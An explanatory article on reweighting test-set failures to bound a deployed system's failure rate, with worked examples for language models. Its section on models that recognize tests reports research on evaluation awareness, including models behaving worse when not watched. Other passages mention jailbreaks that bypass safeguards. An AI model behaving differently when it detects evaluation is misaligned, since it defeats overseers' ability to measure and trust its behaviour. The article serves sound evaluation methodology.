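# Reweighting test-set failures to bound the failure rate in deployment

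## Why a test-set failure rate must be reweighted for deployment

Reweighting estimates how often a system will fail in use when the only graded results come from tests on a different mix of inputs. An evaluator gives each test result a weight, above one if its kind of input is more common in use than in the test set and below one if it is rarer. The weighted average of the failures estimates the failure rate in use, and with further work the evaluator can also put an upper confidence bound on that rate. Statisticians call this technique importance weighting or importance sampling. It works for any system that can be tested on sampled inputs, such as a telephone exchange or a language model.

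### Test inputs and deployment inputs

A distribution assigns a probability to each possible input. The test inputs were drawn from the test distribution, P, while requests in actual use are drawn from the deployment distribution, Q. The failure rate in deployment, R, is the probability that the system fails on an input drawn from Q. Evaluators want to know R, but they counted failures on inputs drawn from P.

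A language model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, so each input x has a probability of failure, written f(x) below. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), two small open models answered 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, five times per prompt in one run and 150 times per prompt in another. The share of unsafe responses was almost the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54% for one model and 0.63% both times for the other. The number of prompts with at least one unsafe response grew from 771 to 1,554 for the first model and from 84 to 290 for the second. Estimating an average failure rate therefore takes few responses per prompt, even one if there are many prompts, but finding out which prompts can fail takes far more.

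Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs changes between P and Q but f(x) stays the same for every input. Medical statisticians call this a difference in case mix. In *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) took a lung-cancer prediction model built on data from a screening trial and estimated its error among everyone in the United States eligible for screening. Their method needs outcomes for the trial population but only patient characteristics for the eligible population. Someone evaluating a language model is in a similar position, with grades for the test prompts and a log of ungraded prompts from users.

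Morrison and colleagues also state that the uncorrected figure is misleading only if some feature both affects the size of the error and is distributed differently in the two populations. A model that failed equally often on every kind of prompt would have the same failure rate under any mix of prompts. The covariate shift assumption is false if the deployed model runs with a different system prompt or has search tools that the tested model lacked, because f(x) itself has then changed and no weighting of the old results will recover R.

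### An example with four kinds of prompt

Suppose an evaluator has run 10,000 test prompts through a model, with one response to each, and every grade is correct. The prompts fall into four categories, and the evaluator knows each category's share of deployment from a log of real use.

| Category | Tests | Share of tests (P) | Failures | Failure rate | Share of deployment (Q) | Weight | Weighted failures |
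|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 5,000 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 30% | 0.6 | 3 |
| Coding | 3,000 | 30% | 6 | 0.2% | 30% | 1 | 6 |
| Health advice | 1,500 | 15% | 6 | 0.4% | 20% | 4/3 | 8 |
| Long agentic tasks | 500 | 5% | 5 | 1.0% | 20% | 4 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 100% | 22 | 0.22% | 100% | | 37 |

An input's weight, or density ratio, is its probability under the deployment distribution Q divided by its probability under the test distribution P. This example assumes that deployment prompts within a category are like the test prompts, so the weight is the category's share of deployment divided by its share of the tests. Long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, make up 20% of use and 5% of the tests, so each of them counts four times. The raw failure rate is 22 in 10,000, or 0.22%. The weighted failures add up to 37, which gives 0.37%. Five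 of the 22 failures were on agentic tasks, and they account for 20 of the weighted total of 37.

Only the shares in the Q column tie the 0.37% to deployment. Evaluators sometimes set such shares by hand. The model comparison in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines accuracy on four benchmarks, with weights of 0.40 for grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 0.30 for the easier levels of a competition-mathematics set, 0.20 for science questions (ARC-Challenge) and 0.10 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The paper presents the result as an illustrative summary and reports how it changes under other weights, since the preferred set-up depends on them. This is a sound use of invented weights because they describe a hypothetical mix, and the same graded tests can be reused for any number of such mixes. If agentic tasks grew to 40% of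 use and the other categories shrank in proportion, the estimate from the same 10,000 grades would be 0.53%. Owen (2018) calls this reuse a "what-if" calculation in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on simulation.

### The reweighting identity

That weighting by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) gives the right answer takes two lines to prove. Average w times f over inputs drawn from P, summing over all possible inputs x:

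Σ P(x) · w(x) · f(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x) / P(x)] · f(x)

= Σ Q(x) · f(x) = R

P(x) cancels, leaving the definition of the failure rate in deployment. This requires the overlap condition, which is that P(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) is, so every input that can occur in deployment could also have occurred in the test set. The result also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs can change but f(x) is the same in the test set and in deployment.

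*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates the same arithmetic with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. An engineer who averages over spans gets 5 metres. A walker spends 20% of the crossing on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span length over the walk is 6.8 metres. Weighting the short spans by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the long ones by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 turns the engineer's average into the walker's: 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 8 = 6.8. Gans uses the bridge to explain why people meet a model's weak spots more often than a benchmark average would lead them to expect.

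*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation with integrals in place of sums. In machine learning, "test distribution" usually means the distribution on which a trained model finally has to perform, so it corresponds to Q here, and the training distribution corresponds to P. Owen's lectures reverse the notation above, using p for the distribution of interest and q for the one the sample was drawn from.

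### The plain and the self-normalized estimate

A real test set is a finite sample, so the evaluator replaces the average over P by an average over n tests. Let yᵢ be 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed, and let wᵢ be its weight. There are two common estimators:

plain: (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / n

self-normalized: (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

In the example both estimates are 0.37%, because the 10,000 weights add up to exactly 10,000. That happens only when the test set contains each category in the same proportions as P. Another random draw might hold 550 agentic tasks and 4,950 everyday questions, with one more agentic failure than before. Its weighted failures would sum to 41 and its weights to 10,170, so the plain estimate would be 0.410% and the self-normalized estimate 0.403%. The plain estimate can also exceed 100%. If every response in that draw had failed, it would be 101.7%,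 while the self-normalized estimate would be 100%.

The plain estimator is unbiased: its average over all the test sets one might have drawn equals R exactly, because, by the identity, each term wᵢyᵢ has average R. But it needs weights that are correct in absolute size. Suppose the evaluator takes a log of 50,000 deployment requests and divides the count in each category by the count of tests: 15,000/5,000, 15,000/3,000, 10,000/1,500 and 10,000/500. Every weight is now five times too large, and the plain estimate is 1.85%. The self-normalized estimate is still 0.37%, because the factor of five cancels between the numerator and denominator. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) notes that, in general, multiplicative constants in the weights affect the plain estimator but not the self-normalized one. This is useful because many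 methods estimate weights only up to a constant.

Self-normalization introduces a slight bias. Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, observe that it can reduce the spread of the estimates but makes them biased, and they propose a way to shrink the bias without increasing the spread. The bias rarely matters for a large test set. According to *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), which uses the self-normalized form to simulate quantum circuits, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard deviation only in proportion to 1/√n. In the four-category example, if the true failure rates are the measured ones, the bias makes the estimated failure rate too low by about 0.00004 percentage points, some 2,400 times less than the standard deviation of about 0.10.

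An unbiased weighted estimate can still be too low for most data sets. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, simulated 10,000 data sets in which the sampled inputs were more narrowly spread than the inputs of interest. The weighted estimate was right on average, but it was too low for most data sets and far too high for a minority. With two observations per data set, underestimates outnumbered overestimates two to one, and the proportions evened out as the data sets grew. When the sampled inputs were more widely spread than the inputs of interest, the skew was in the opposite direction.

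Even a test set of 10,000 can have this problem, because the reliability of the estimate depends on the number of heavily weighted failures. If the example had only 1,000 tests in the same proportions, 50 would be agentic tasks, each with a 1% chance of failure. In about 60% of such test sets, no agentic task would fail, so the category that contributes more than half of R would add nothing to the estimate. In the rest, each agentic failure would add 0.4 percentage points, which is more than the entire true rate. The estimate is correct on average over all these test sets, but hardly any single test set gives an estimate close to the true rate.

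### What a confidence bound guarantees

An estimate from a sample can fall below the true rate by chance, so evaluators who need a safe figure report an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the sample that lies above the true rate with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. For a count of failures in independent, unweighted tests, the standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is computed from exact binomial probabilities. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which a count as low as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. For 22 failures in 10,000 tests, it is about 0.31%. A system with that failure rate would average 31 failures in 10,000 tests and would have 22 or fewer in about 5% of test sets.

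The 95% confidence level means that if many evaluators each drew a fresh test set from the same distribution and computed the bound in the same way, at least 95% of them would get a bound above the true rate. It is not the probability that this particular system's true rate is below 0.31%. Calculating that probability requires a distribution over possible failure rates, chosen before looking at any test results. The guarantee covers only random variation in which tests are drawn. It doesn't cover wrong grades, changes to the model after testing, or tests that aren't independent, such as 500 agentic tasks made from 20 templates with the names altered.

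The most important limitation for deployment is that the guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. The 0.31% upper bound is for the failure rate under P, and it is lower than the reweighted estimate of the failure rate under Q, which is 0.37%. More tests from P would widen this gap. With a million tests and the same raw failure rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound would fall to about 0.23%, and the evaluator would be more certain of it.

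The estimate of 0.37% is less than one standard deviation (about 0.10 percentage points) above 0.31%, so these data do not prove that R exceeds 0.31%. But there is no longer any reason to treat 0.31% as a 95% bound on R. A valid bound must also allow for the scatter of the weighted estimate, so it will be above 0.37%.

### Origins of the method

Software engineers were tying confidence statements to a stated pattern of use by the 1980s. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) defined a program's operational profile as the specification of its inputs and their relative frequencies, and told testers to select test cases in proportion to those frequencies. A tester could then make a statement about the probability of the program running without failure "in a probabilistically defined environment". In their worked example, 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time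 gave a most likely rate of 0.85 failures per hour and a 95% upper limit of 1.467. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to determine the profile.

Musa and Ackerman's approach makes P equal to Q from the start, so every weight is one, but they also allowed for the two to differ. Testers who want to find faults quickly avoid repeating similar cases, which makes the failure rate higher in testing than in use. Musa and Ackerman corrected for this with a single "compression factor". If the factor is two, the expected rate in operation is half the measured rate. Reweighting makes a similar correction separately for each kind of input, so it can raise the estimate as well as lower it.

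The weighting formula is older and comes from simulation. Kimura and Hino credit importance sampling to Kahn and Harris in 1951. Owen describes its typical use, which is to study an event so rare that direct simulation would almost never produce it, such as a blackout or the failure of an insurance company. The analyst simulates from a distorted distribution in which the event happens often, then corrects for the distortion with weights. *Optimality in importance sampling* (LLorente and Martino, 2025) stresses that, done well, this gives a more precise answer than sampling from the distribution of interest. Analysts running simulations get this benefit because they choose the sampling distribution to suit the question, whereas evaluators usually inherit a test set. The test set in the example has the fewest tests in the category that fails most often, which is the opposite of the distortion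 that would help.

The term covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira (2000). *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* addresses the problem of fitting a statistical model. When the model's form is wrong, as it nearly always is, the fit depends on how the observations are weighted. Shimodaira showed that for large samples the best weight is the density of the covariate (the input) in the population divided by its density in the observations. He noted the connection with sample surveys, where statisticians had long weighted respondents to match a population. An evaluator uses the same ratio to weight the test results of a model that is already fixed.

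### The order of work

The example assumed four categories, exact deployment shares and a test set that contained some of everything. In practice, establishing these is the hard part. An evaluator first chooses the features that define a kind of input, because the weights can correct only for differences in those features. The evaluator then checks coverage. If 5% of real requests are in a language that the test set could not have contained, no finite weight will make up for the missing tests. For the remaining kinds of input, the evaluator estimates the weights, usually by comparing the test prompts with ungraded prompts from deployment.

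Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, so it is worth measuring the remaining precision before computing any bound. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tests that would give about the same precision. A low value is a reason to run more tests of the heavily weighted kinds. The next step is to compute the upper bound on R, first as if the weights were exact and then with an allowance for their error. The last step is to check the estimate against failure rates measured in deployment, wherever someone has graded a sample of real use.

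## Choosing the features on which the weights depend

In the four-category example, each test's weight depends only on the category of its prompt. The evaluator could have used a finer description of the input, such as the exact prompt, the whole conversation, or everything the model receives, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools and files. The evaluator could also use a description coarser than these, such as topic and length. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used the conversation. They took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They excluded conversations with file attachments and all traffic from enterprise customers and the API, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic.

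### The condition on the chosen features

Write z for the chosen features of an input. Let f_P(z) be the probability of failure among test inputs with those features, and f_Q(z) the same probability among deployment inputs. Reweighting requires f_P(z) = f_Q(z) for every z that occurs in deployment. With many tests, the weighted average approaches Σ Q(z) · f_P(z), so it misses the true rate by

R − Σ Q(z) · f_P(z) = Σ Q(z) · [f_Q(z) − f_P(z)].

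An error in one category's estimated failure rate affects the estimate of R in proportion to that category's share of deployment. Agentic tasks make up 20% of use in the example, so if their failure rate is underestimated by one percentage point, the estimate of R is 0.2 points too low.

If z is everything the model receives, the condition holds almost by construction for a single response, because a fixed model with fixed sampling settings gives the same distribution of responses whenever it receives the same context. Any sign of a test that the model could detect is part of that context. An agentic run also depends on what the tools return at each step, so for agentic runs z has to include the state of the files and services behind the tools.

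This protection is lost when z is only a summary of the input, because f_P(z) and f_Q(z) are averages over different inputs. They are equal if all inputs with the same z fail equally often, or if test and deployment have the same mix of inputs within each z. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an extreme case. Points lie on a square, and the correct label depends only on whether a point is in the upper or lower half. The test points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the deployment points fill the other two. A classifier that looks only at left–right position can be correct on every test point and wrong on every deployment point. An evaluator who used that position as the only feature would find the same distribution in both samples, give every test point a weight of one, and report a failure rate of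 zero when the true rate is 100%.

### How the condition fails

Each row of this table changes one thing about deployment in the four-category example. An evaluator who weights by category alone would report 0.37% in every case.

| Difference in deployment | Category | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use | True R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of agentic tasks are long, against 20% in the tests | Agentic | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.57% |
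| Half of coding requests give the model a terminal | Coding | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.43% |
| 2% of health prompts use a new jailbreak | Health | 0.4% | 0.99% | 0.49% |
| The model fails twice as often when it sees no sign of a test | All | 0.22% unweighted | twice the tested rate in each category | 0.74% |

In the first row, the tests contained 400 short agentic tasks with two failures (0.5%) and 100 long ones with three (3%). Long tasks make up a larger share of agentic tasks in deployment, so the category's average failure rate is higher there. The evaluator can correct for this by splitting the category, which gives short tasks a weight of 2 and long tasks a weight of 12. The estimate then rises to the correct 0.57%, but the three failures on long tasks now account for 36 of the 57 weighted failures.

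Suppose the model fails on 0.6% of coding requests when it has a terminal, but no test gave it one. Splitting coding requests by terminal access doesn't help, because the new category has deployment requests but no tests. Those requests belong to the uncovered share, the fraction of deployment inputs of kinds that the test set could not contain. Even when the tests include tools, the tools may behave differently from those in deployment. Agentic coding can involve hundreds of calls that read or change files, repositories and network services. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools, then asked a second model to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run. The second model chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood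 at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. Mismatched environments also caused the study's largest forecast errors.

Users change their behavior too. In the third row, a jailbreak (a prompt written to bypass a model's safeguards) works 30% of the time, and 2% of health requests contain it. Attackers look for inputs with a high f(x), so the inputs within a category shift toward those more likely to cause failures, while the category's share of traffic stays the same. Ordinary use also changes with new applications, world events and seasons. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehavior rates within one model's deployment was greater than the median change from one deployment to the next, although updates to the system prompt may account for some of it. An estimate based on last month's log therefore depends on users continuing to behave as they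 did then.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in the internal activations of six open-weight models. They computed a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and scored real user prompts and benchmark prompts along that direction. In every model's best layer, the score ranked a randomly chosen user prompt and benchmark prompt in the right order more than 70% of the time. A judge model also read 3,000 answers per model to prompts from an honesty benchmark and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The judge's scores were almost unrelated to the activation scores, so an evaluator cannot rule out recognition by searching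 transcripts for remarks about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such remarks as a lower bound on awareness, partly because most developers release only some of a model's reasoning.

Recognizing a test affects the estimate only if it changes how often the model fails, and the evidence on that is mixed. Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models, and the answers changed little at most, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But that experiment does not remove recognition that the model leaves unstated. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some misaligned behavior increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, according to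 system-card passages reproduced by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also offered a more reassuring explanation, that the model may use the thought "this could be a test" as one way of spotting misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported only modest effects on behavior. The testing organization Apollo was less confident about GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI, quoted Apollo as saying that, because the model was more aware of being tested, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations, so the condition seems more doubtful for harmful health advice than for a bug in a sorting function.

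### Rich features or coarse ones

Including the signs of a test among the features might remove the problem, but it would probably leave little overlap between the test set and production. In Williams and colleagues' measurements, GPT-5.2 produced the responses, and separate calls to GPT-5.2 labeled each complete exchange as production traffic or an evaluation. This detector labeled 98.9–100% of exchanges from every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The groups included alignment tests, competition mathematics and coding tasks, some public and some private. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file named solution.py. Many of the production conversations it mislabeled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

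Suppose the detector flags 98.9% of the 10,000 tests in the example as evaluations, and the evaluator adds this label to the features. The 9,890 flagged tests get a weight of 0.054. The other 110 have to represent 94.62% of deployment, so each gets a weight of 86. If they fail at the raw rate of 0.22%, there is a 78% chance that none of them failed, and the weighted estimate would then be close to zero. If the detector flags every test, 94.62% of deployment has no tests at all. Leaving the label out keeps the largest weight at 4, but the evaluator then has to assume that flagged and unflagged prompts in the same category fail equally often. (The detector also read the model's responses, so the prompts alone may be somewhat harder to tell apart.)

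Splitting a category can never reduce the largest weight, because the category's weight is the average of its parts' weights over the tests, so at least one part must weigh as much as the whole. Four-fifths of the agentic tests have a weight of 2 and one-fifth have a weight of 12, which averages to the original 4. Splitting leaves the weights unchanged only if the parts occur in the same proportions in test and deployment, and then the split is unnecessary.

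### Overlap in high dimensions

Causal inference has the same conflict. A researcher who compares treated and untreated people without a randomized experiment adjusts for their characteristics, or covariates. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) observe in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that adding covariates makes it more plausible that treatment is as good as random among similar people, but also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment, which weakens overlap. For an evaluator, deployment inputs correspond to treated people and test inputs to untreated people.

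Their results assume strict overlap. Let e(z) be the probability that an input with features z came from deployment when the two groups are pooled. Strict overlap requires e(z) to lie between η and 1 − η for some η above zero. If the pool contains equal numbers from both groups, the weight is e(z)/(1 − e(z)), so η = 0.2 limits the weights to between ¼ and 4. The example's weights, from 0.6 to 4, fall within these limits.

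The best guess about where an input came from is right with probability e(z) or 1 − e(z), whichever is larger, so under strict overlap no classifier can be right more than a fraction 1 − η of the time. For η = 0.2, the limit is 80%. In the example, the best classifier that uses only the category is right 60% of the time. OpenAI's detector would be right about 96.8% of the time on an equal mixture of tests and production conversations, if we use its lowest rate on the evaluations. D'Amour and colleagues also show that the share of inputs with e(z) between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. With features as informative as the detector's, that share is at most 3.2% divided by 0.2, or about 16%, so at least 84% of the pool would have weights outside the range from ¼ to 4. Dropping those inputs, which statisticians call trimming, would restore overlap, but the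 failure rate would then describe a different and much smaller population.

An evaluator needs slightly less than strict overlap, because a weight of zero does no harm. If the only requirement is that no weight exceeds M, the best classifier for telling test inputs from deployment inputs has an error rate of at least 1/(2M) on an equal mixture of the two. For M = 4, its accuracy is at most 87.5%.

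The restriction becomes tighter as features are added. For η = 0.2 and p independent features, each with a standard deviation of one, D'Amour and colleagues' bound limits the average difference between the test and deployment means to 1.5/√p, which is 0.15 for 100 features and 0.015 for 10,000. Many small differences, each harmless alone, can therefore add up to a failure of overlap. The bound need not shrink if the features are strongly correlated and reflect a few underlying factors. Even with prompt length as the only feature, the weight can grow without limit as prompts get longer. This happens if the logarithm of prompt length has a normal distribution with the same spread in both samples and a slightly higher mean in deployment.

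Later work has concentrated on finding where overlap fails. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues, in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, assess overlap assuming only that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) aims to describe the region of overlap in terms decision-makers can interpret. An evaluator could use such a description to state which kinds of prompt a failure rate covers. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) points out that researchers can also check combinations of covariates. For example, a test set may contain plenty of long prompts and plenty of prompts with tools but almost no long prompts with tools.

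D'Amour and colleagues suggest removing information that distinguishes the groups, provided that the remaining covariates still make treatment as good as random. They also discuss the prognostic score, a summary that contains everything in the covariates that is relevant to the outcome. Overlap in that score can be enough even when the groups do not overlap in the full set of covariates. An evaluator following this approach would choose features that predict failure and leave out those that only reveal where a prompt came from. If failure depends only on the category and the number of steps, the solution.py cue can be dropped. But 22 failures are very little evidence for deciding what failure depends on, and whether the model behaves differently when it sees such a cue is the question in dispute.

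### Evidence for a choice of features

A sample with known outcomes from both distributions allows a direct check of the condition. *Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues, 2021) tested feature sets this way on simulated supernovae, where the task is to identify type Ia. The labeled sample of 1,102 objects overrepresented bright ones, and the target sample held 20,216. The paper estimated each object's probability of being in the labeled sample and divided the combined samples into five groups by that probability. When the estimate used only distance and brightness, type Ia supernovae made up 82% of the labeled objects in the second group and 24% of the target objects. With 102 features, the shares were 23% and 22%, which made the condition far more credible there. The extra features did not fix the shortage of labeled objects in the last three groups, which together held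 25 labeled and 12,765 target objects with two features, and 24 and 12,766 with 102.

Most evaluators have no labels from deployment when they choose features, but they can compare failure rates between sources of prompts within a category. Suppose 900 of the health prompts came from a public benchmark and produced one failure, while doctors wrote the other 600, which produced five. If both sources had the same failure rate, at least five of the six failures would fall among the doctors' prompts only about 4% of the time. The evaluator should look for what distinguishes the doctors' prompts and add it to the features. The check is weak when there are few failures. With five agentic failures and two equally large sources, all five would come from one source 6% of the time by chance, so even that result would not be conclusive. Counting milder faults, which are more common, makes the comparison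 more powerful if they have the same causes as the serious ones.

Agreement between benchmarks does not show that recognizing a test is harmless, because all of them may look like tests. At least one source should consist of real conversations, such as WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Another approach is to keep the task the same and change only the cue. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) does this with open models, framing the same task as an evaluation or as deployment and measuring whether safety-relevant behavior shifts. Williams and colleagues similarly isolated the effect of the environment by having GPT-5.4 answer again from the beginnings of its own production conversations and comparing the failure rates with those in production. The model and the conversations were the same, so a difference beyond chance had to come from the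 environment.

The strongest evidence is a small graded sample from deployment, concentrated on the categories where an error would change R most. In the example these are the agentic tasks. Suppose the evaluator grades 1,000 of them from real use and treats 16 or more failures as a sign that the tested rate of 1% is too low. This happens about 5% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and about 84% of the time if it is 2%. With 300 graded tasks the expected counts are three and six failures, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The tested rate is also uncertain, since it comes from five failures in 500 tasks, so a real comparison would have less power than these figures suggest. The evaluator should also fix the features before looking at which tests failed. Otherwise the evaluator could try several ways of splitting the categories and keep the one with the lowest estimate, and a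 confidence bound computed afterwards would not account for that search.

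## Deployment inputs that the test set does not cover

The choice of features also determines which deployment requests have no counterpart among the tests. These requests violate the overlap condition, which many papers call the support condition. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with a probability above zero, and the condition requires the support of the deployment distribution Q to lie inside the support of the test distribution P. A kind of prompt that occurs only in deployment would need an infinite weight, and the evaluator has no test to give that weight to.

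Suppose that 1% of deployment requests in the four-category example include a document longer than 50 pages, and that the test set could not have contained any such requests. The four tested categories make up the other 99% in the same proportions as before, so each weight falls by 1%, to 0.594, 0.99, 1.32 and 3.96. The weighted failures add up to 36.63, which gives a plain estimate of 0.366%. R is 0.366% if the model handles every long document correctly and 1.366% if it fails on all of them, but the estimate is the same in both cases.

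### The worst-case bound

The gap becomes visible when the failure rate in deployment is split into two sums:

R = Σ Q(x) · f(x) over covered inputs + Σ Q(x) · f(x) over uncovered inputs

On covered inputs Q(x) equals P(x) · w(x), so the weighted average of the test results estimates their sum correctly. No test contributes to the sum over uncovered inputs. Each f(x) in that sum is between 0 and 1, and the probabilities Q(x) add up to the uncovered share ε, so the sum is between 0 and ε. Hence

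R ≤ (weighted failures on covered inputs) + ε

In the example, the bound is 0.366% + 1% = 1.366%. A million more tests of the four categories would make the 0.366% more precise but would not change the 1%. The bound would be at least 1% even if the model had passed every test.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove the corresponding result for logs of systems such as recommenders, where the uncovered cases are actions that the old system never took in a given situation. The weighted estimate leaves out exactly the outcomes of those actions. More data does not reduce the resulting bias, and neither does clipping, which only reduces variance.

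The plain estimator in effect records a zero for every uncovered input, and the harm this does depends on whether zero is a good or bad score. When Sachdeva and colleagues scored actions from 0 to 1, zero was the worst possible score, and a system trained on the weighted estimates tended to avoid untested actions. When they shifted the scale to run from −1 to 0, zero became the best possible score, and the trained systems got much worse. Zero is also the best possible failure rate.

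Johansson and colleagues prove a more general bound that lets the evaluator also treat thinly tested inputs as uncovered. Those inputs get a weight of one, and the bound grows by the difference between their share of deployment and their share of the tests. This avoids large weights but can make the bound much looser. In the original four-category example, treating agentic tasks this way would cut their weight from 4 to 1 and add 15 percentage points to the bound.

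### Measuring the uncovered share

*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) includes a similar extra term for deployment inputs outside the support of the labeled sample. The paper notes that this term cannot exceed the probability of those inputs, and assumes that it is small. An evaluator with a deployment log can measure that probability by sorting requests by kind, without any grading.

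The evaluator draws a random sample from the log, counts the requests of untested kinds and uses the count to compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on ε, the share of such requests. If a sample of 3,000 contains none, ε is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, because about 5% of samples that size would contain none if the share were 0.1%. If 1% of requests come with long documents, which the test set lacks, the sample will contain about 30 of them, and a count of 30 gives a bound of 1.35%.

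The statement about R depends on two bounds, one for the failures on covered inputs and one for ε. The probability that at least one of them is too low is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities, so 95% confidence overall can be guaranteed by keeping that sum to 5%. An even split gives each bound 97.5% confidence, as in the 2015 paper, which also combines a labeled and an unlabeled sample. At that confidence, finding no uncovered inputs in a sample of 3,000 gives an upper bound on ε of 0.12%, and finding 30 gives 1.42%.

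Splitting the 5% error probability unevenly is usually better, since ungraded requests are easy to collect and graded failures are scarce. If none of 30,000 deployment requests is of an untested kind, then ε, the share of such requests in deployment, is below about 0.015% at 99% confidence. This uses one percentage point of the error probability and leaves four for the bound on failures.

If U is an upper bound on the failure rate among covered requests alone, the combined bound is (1 − ε) · U + ε, with ε replaced by its upper bound. This form suits the self-normalized estimate, which applies only to covered requests.

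The Clopper–Pearson calculation treats the logged requests as independent draws from Q. A sample of 3,000 requests from 20 customers is much less informative than 3,000 independent draws would be. The log also contains only past requests, so it cannot include kinds of requests that will first appear when the new system is released.

A kind of request can be missing from the test set even if the test distribution P includes it. If long documents are 1% of deployment and none appeared in 10,000 random tests, their share of P is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Their weight would then be at least 33. The overlap condition may still hold, but this test set provides no data for estimating the failure rate on long documents. It is safer to count every kind of request without tests as uncovered.

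### Why missing coverage is hard to notice

The true weights average 1 − ε over P, which is the share of deployment that the tests cover. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore estimate the uncovered share as one minus the average weight. In the example the average weight is 0.99. But the average of 10,000 weights has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so 0.99 is only 1.4 standard deviations below one and could easily be due to chance. Counting the 30 long documents in a log of 3,000 requests is a far more sensitive check.

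Self-normalization removes even this clue. The evaluator divides the 36.63 weighted failures by the sum of the weights, 9,900, and gets 0.37%, the same figure as before the example included long documents. This is equivalent to assuming that uncovered requests fail as often as covered ones do on average. The clue also disappears if the evaluator asks a language model to sort the log into the four known categories with no fifth option, because every long-document request is then assigned to one of the four and the uncovered share comes out as zero.

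The usual tool for estimating weights, a classifier trained to tell test prompts from deployment prompts, doesn't reveal such gaps either. It might give a 95% probability that a 60-page request came from deployment. If the training data has equal numbers of each, this corresponds to a weight of 19, which looks large but usable. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* notes that, in general, an input can have a moderate probability of this kind and still lie outside the support. The evaluator also computes weights only for the test prompts, so the 60-page request never enters the calculation.

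The evaluator has to define coverage by features of the prompts, such as category or document length. Almost every free-text prompt is new, so if coverage required a word-for-word match in the test set, ε would be close to 100% and the bound would be useless. The value of ε depends on which features the evaluator picks. In the example, every request is covered if category is the only feature, but 1% are uncovered once document length is added.

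Checking coverage on a coarse feature can also make a test set seem to cover deployment inputs that it does not. Johansson and colleagues discuss a standard image task in which the labeled examples are plain handwritten digits and the images of interest are digits laid over color photographs. All ten digits occur in both sets, so an evaluator who judged coverage by digit alone would see no gap, even though no plain image could be one of the color images. In earlier work, classifiers trained only on the plain digits were right on more than 55% of the color images, compared with more than 95% for classifiers trained on labeled color images.

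### Why covariate shift alone is not enough

The covariate shift assumption does not help with uncovered inputs. It states that f(x) is the same in the test set and in deployment, but there are no test results from which to learn f(x) for an input that the tests could not contain. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) describes the tested distribution of outcomes as "arbitrary on the mismatched region". For the same reason, according to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), existing measures of how far f has changed between two distributions are undefined when the distributions have different supports.

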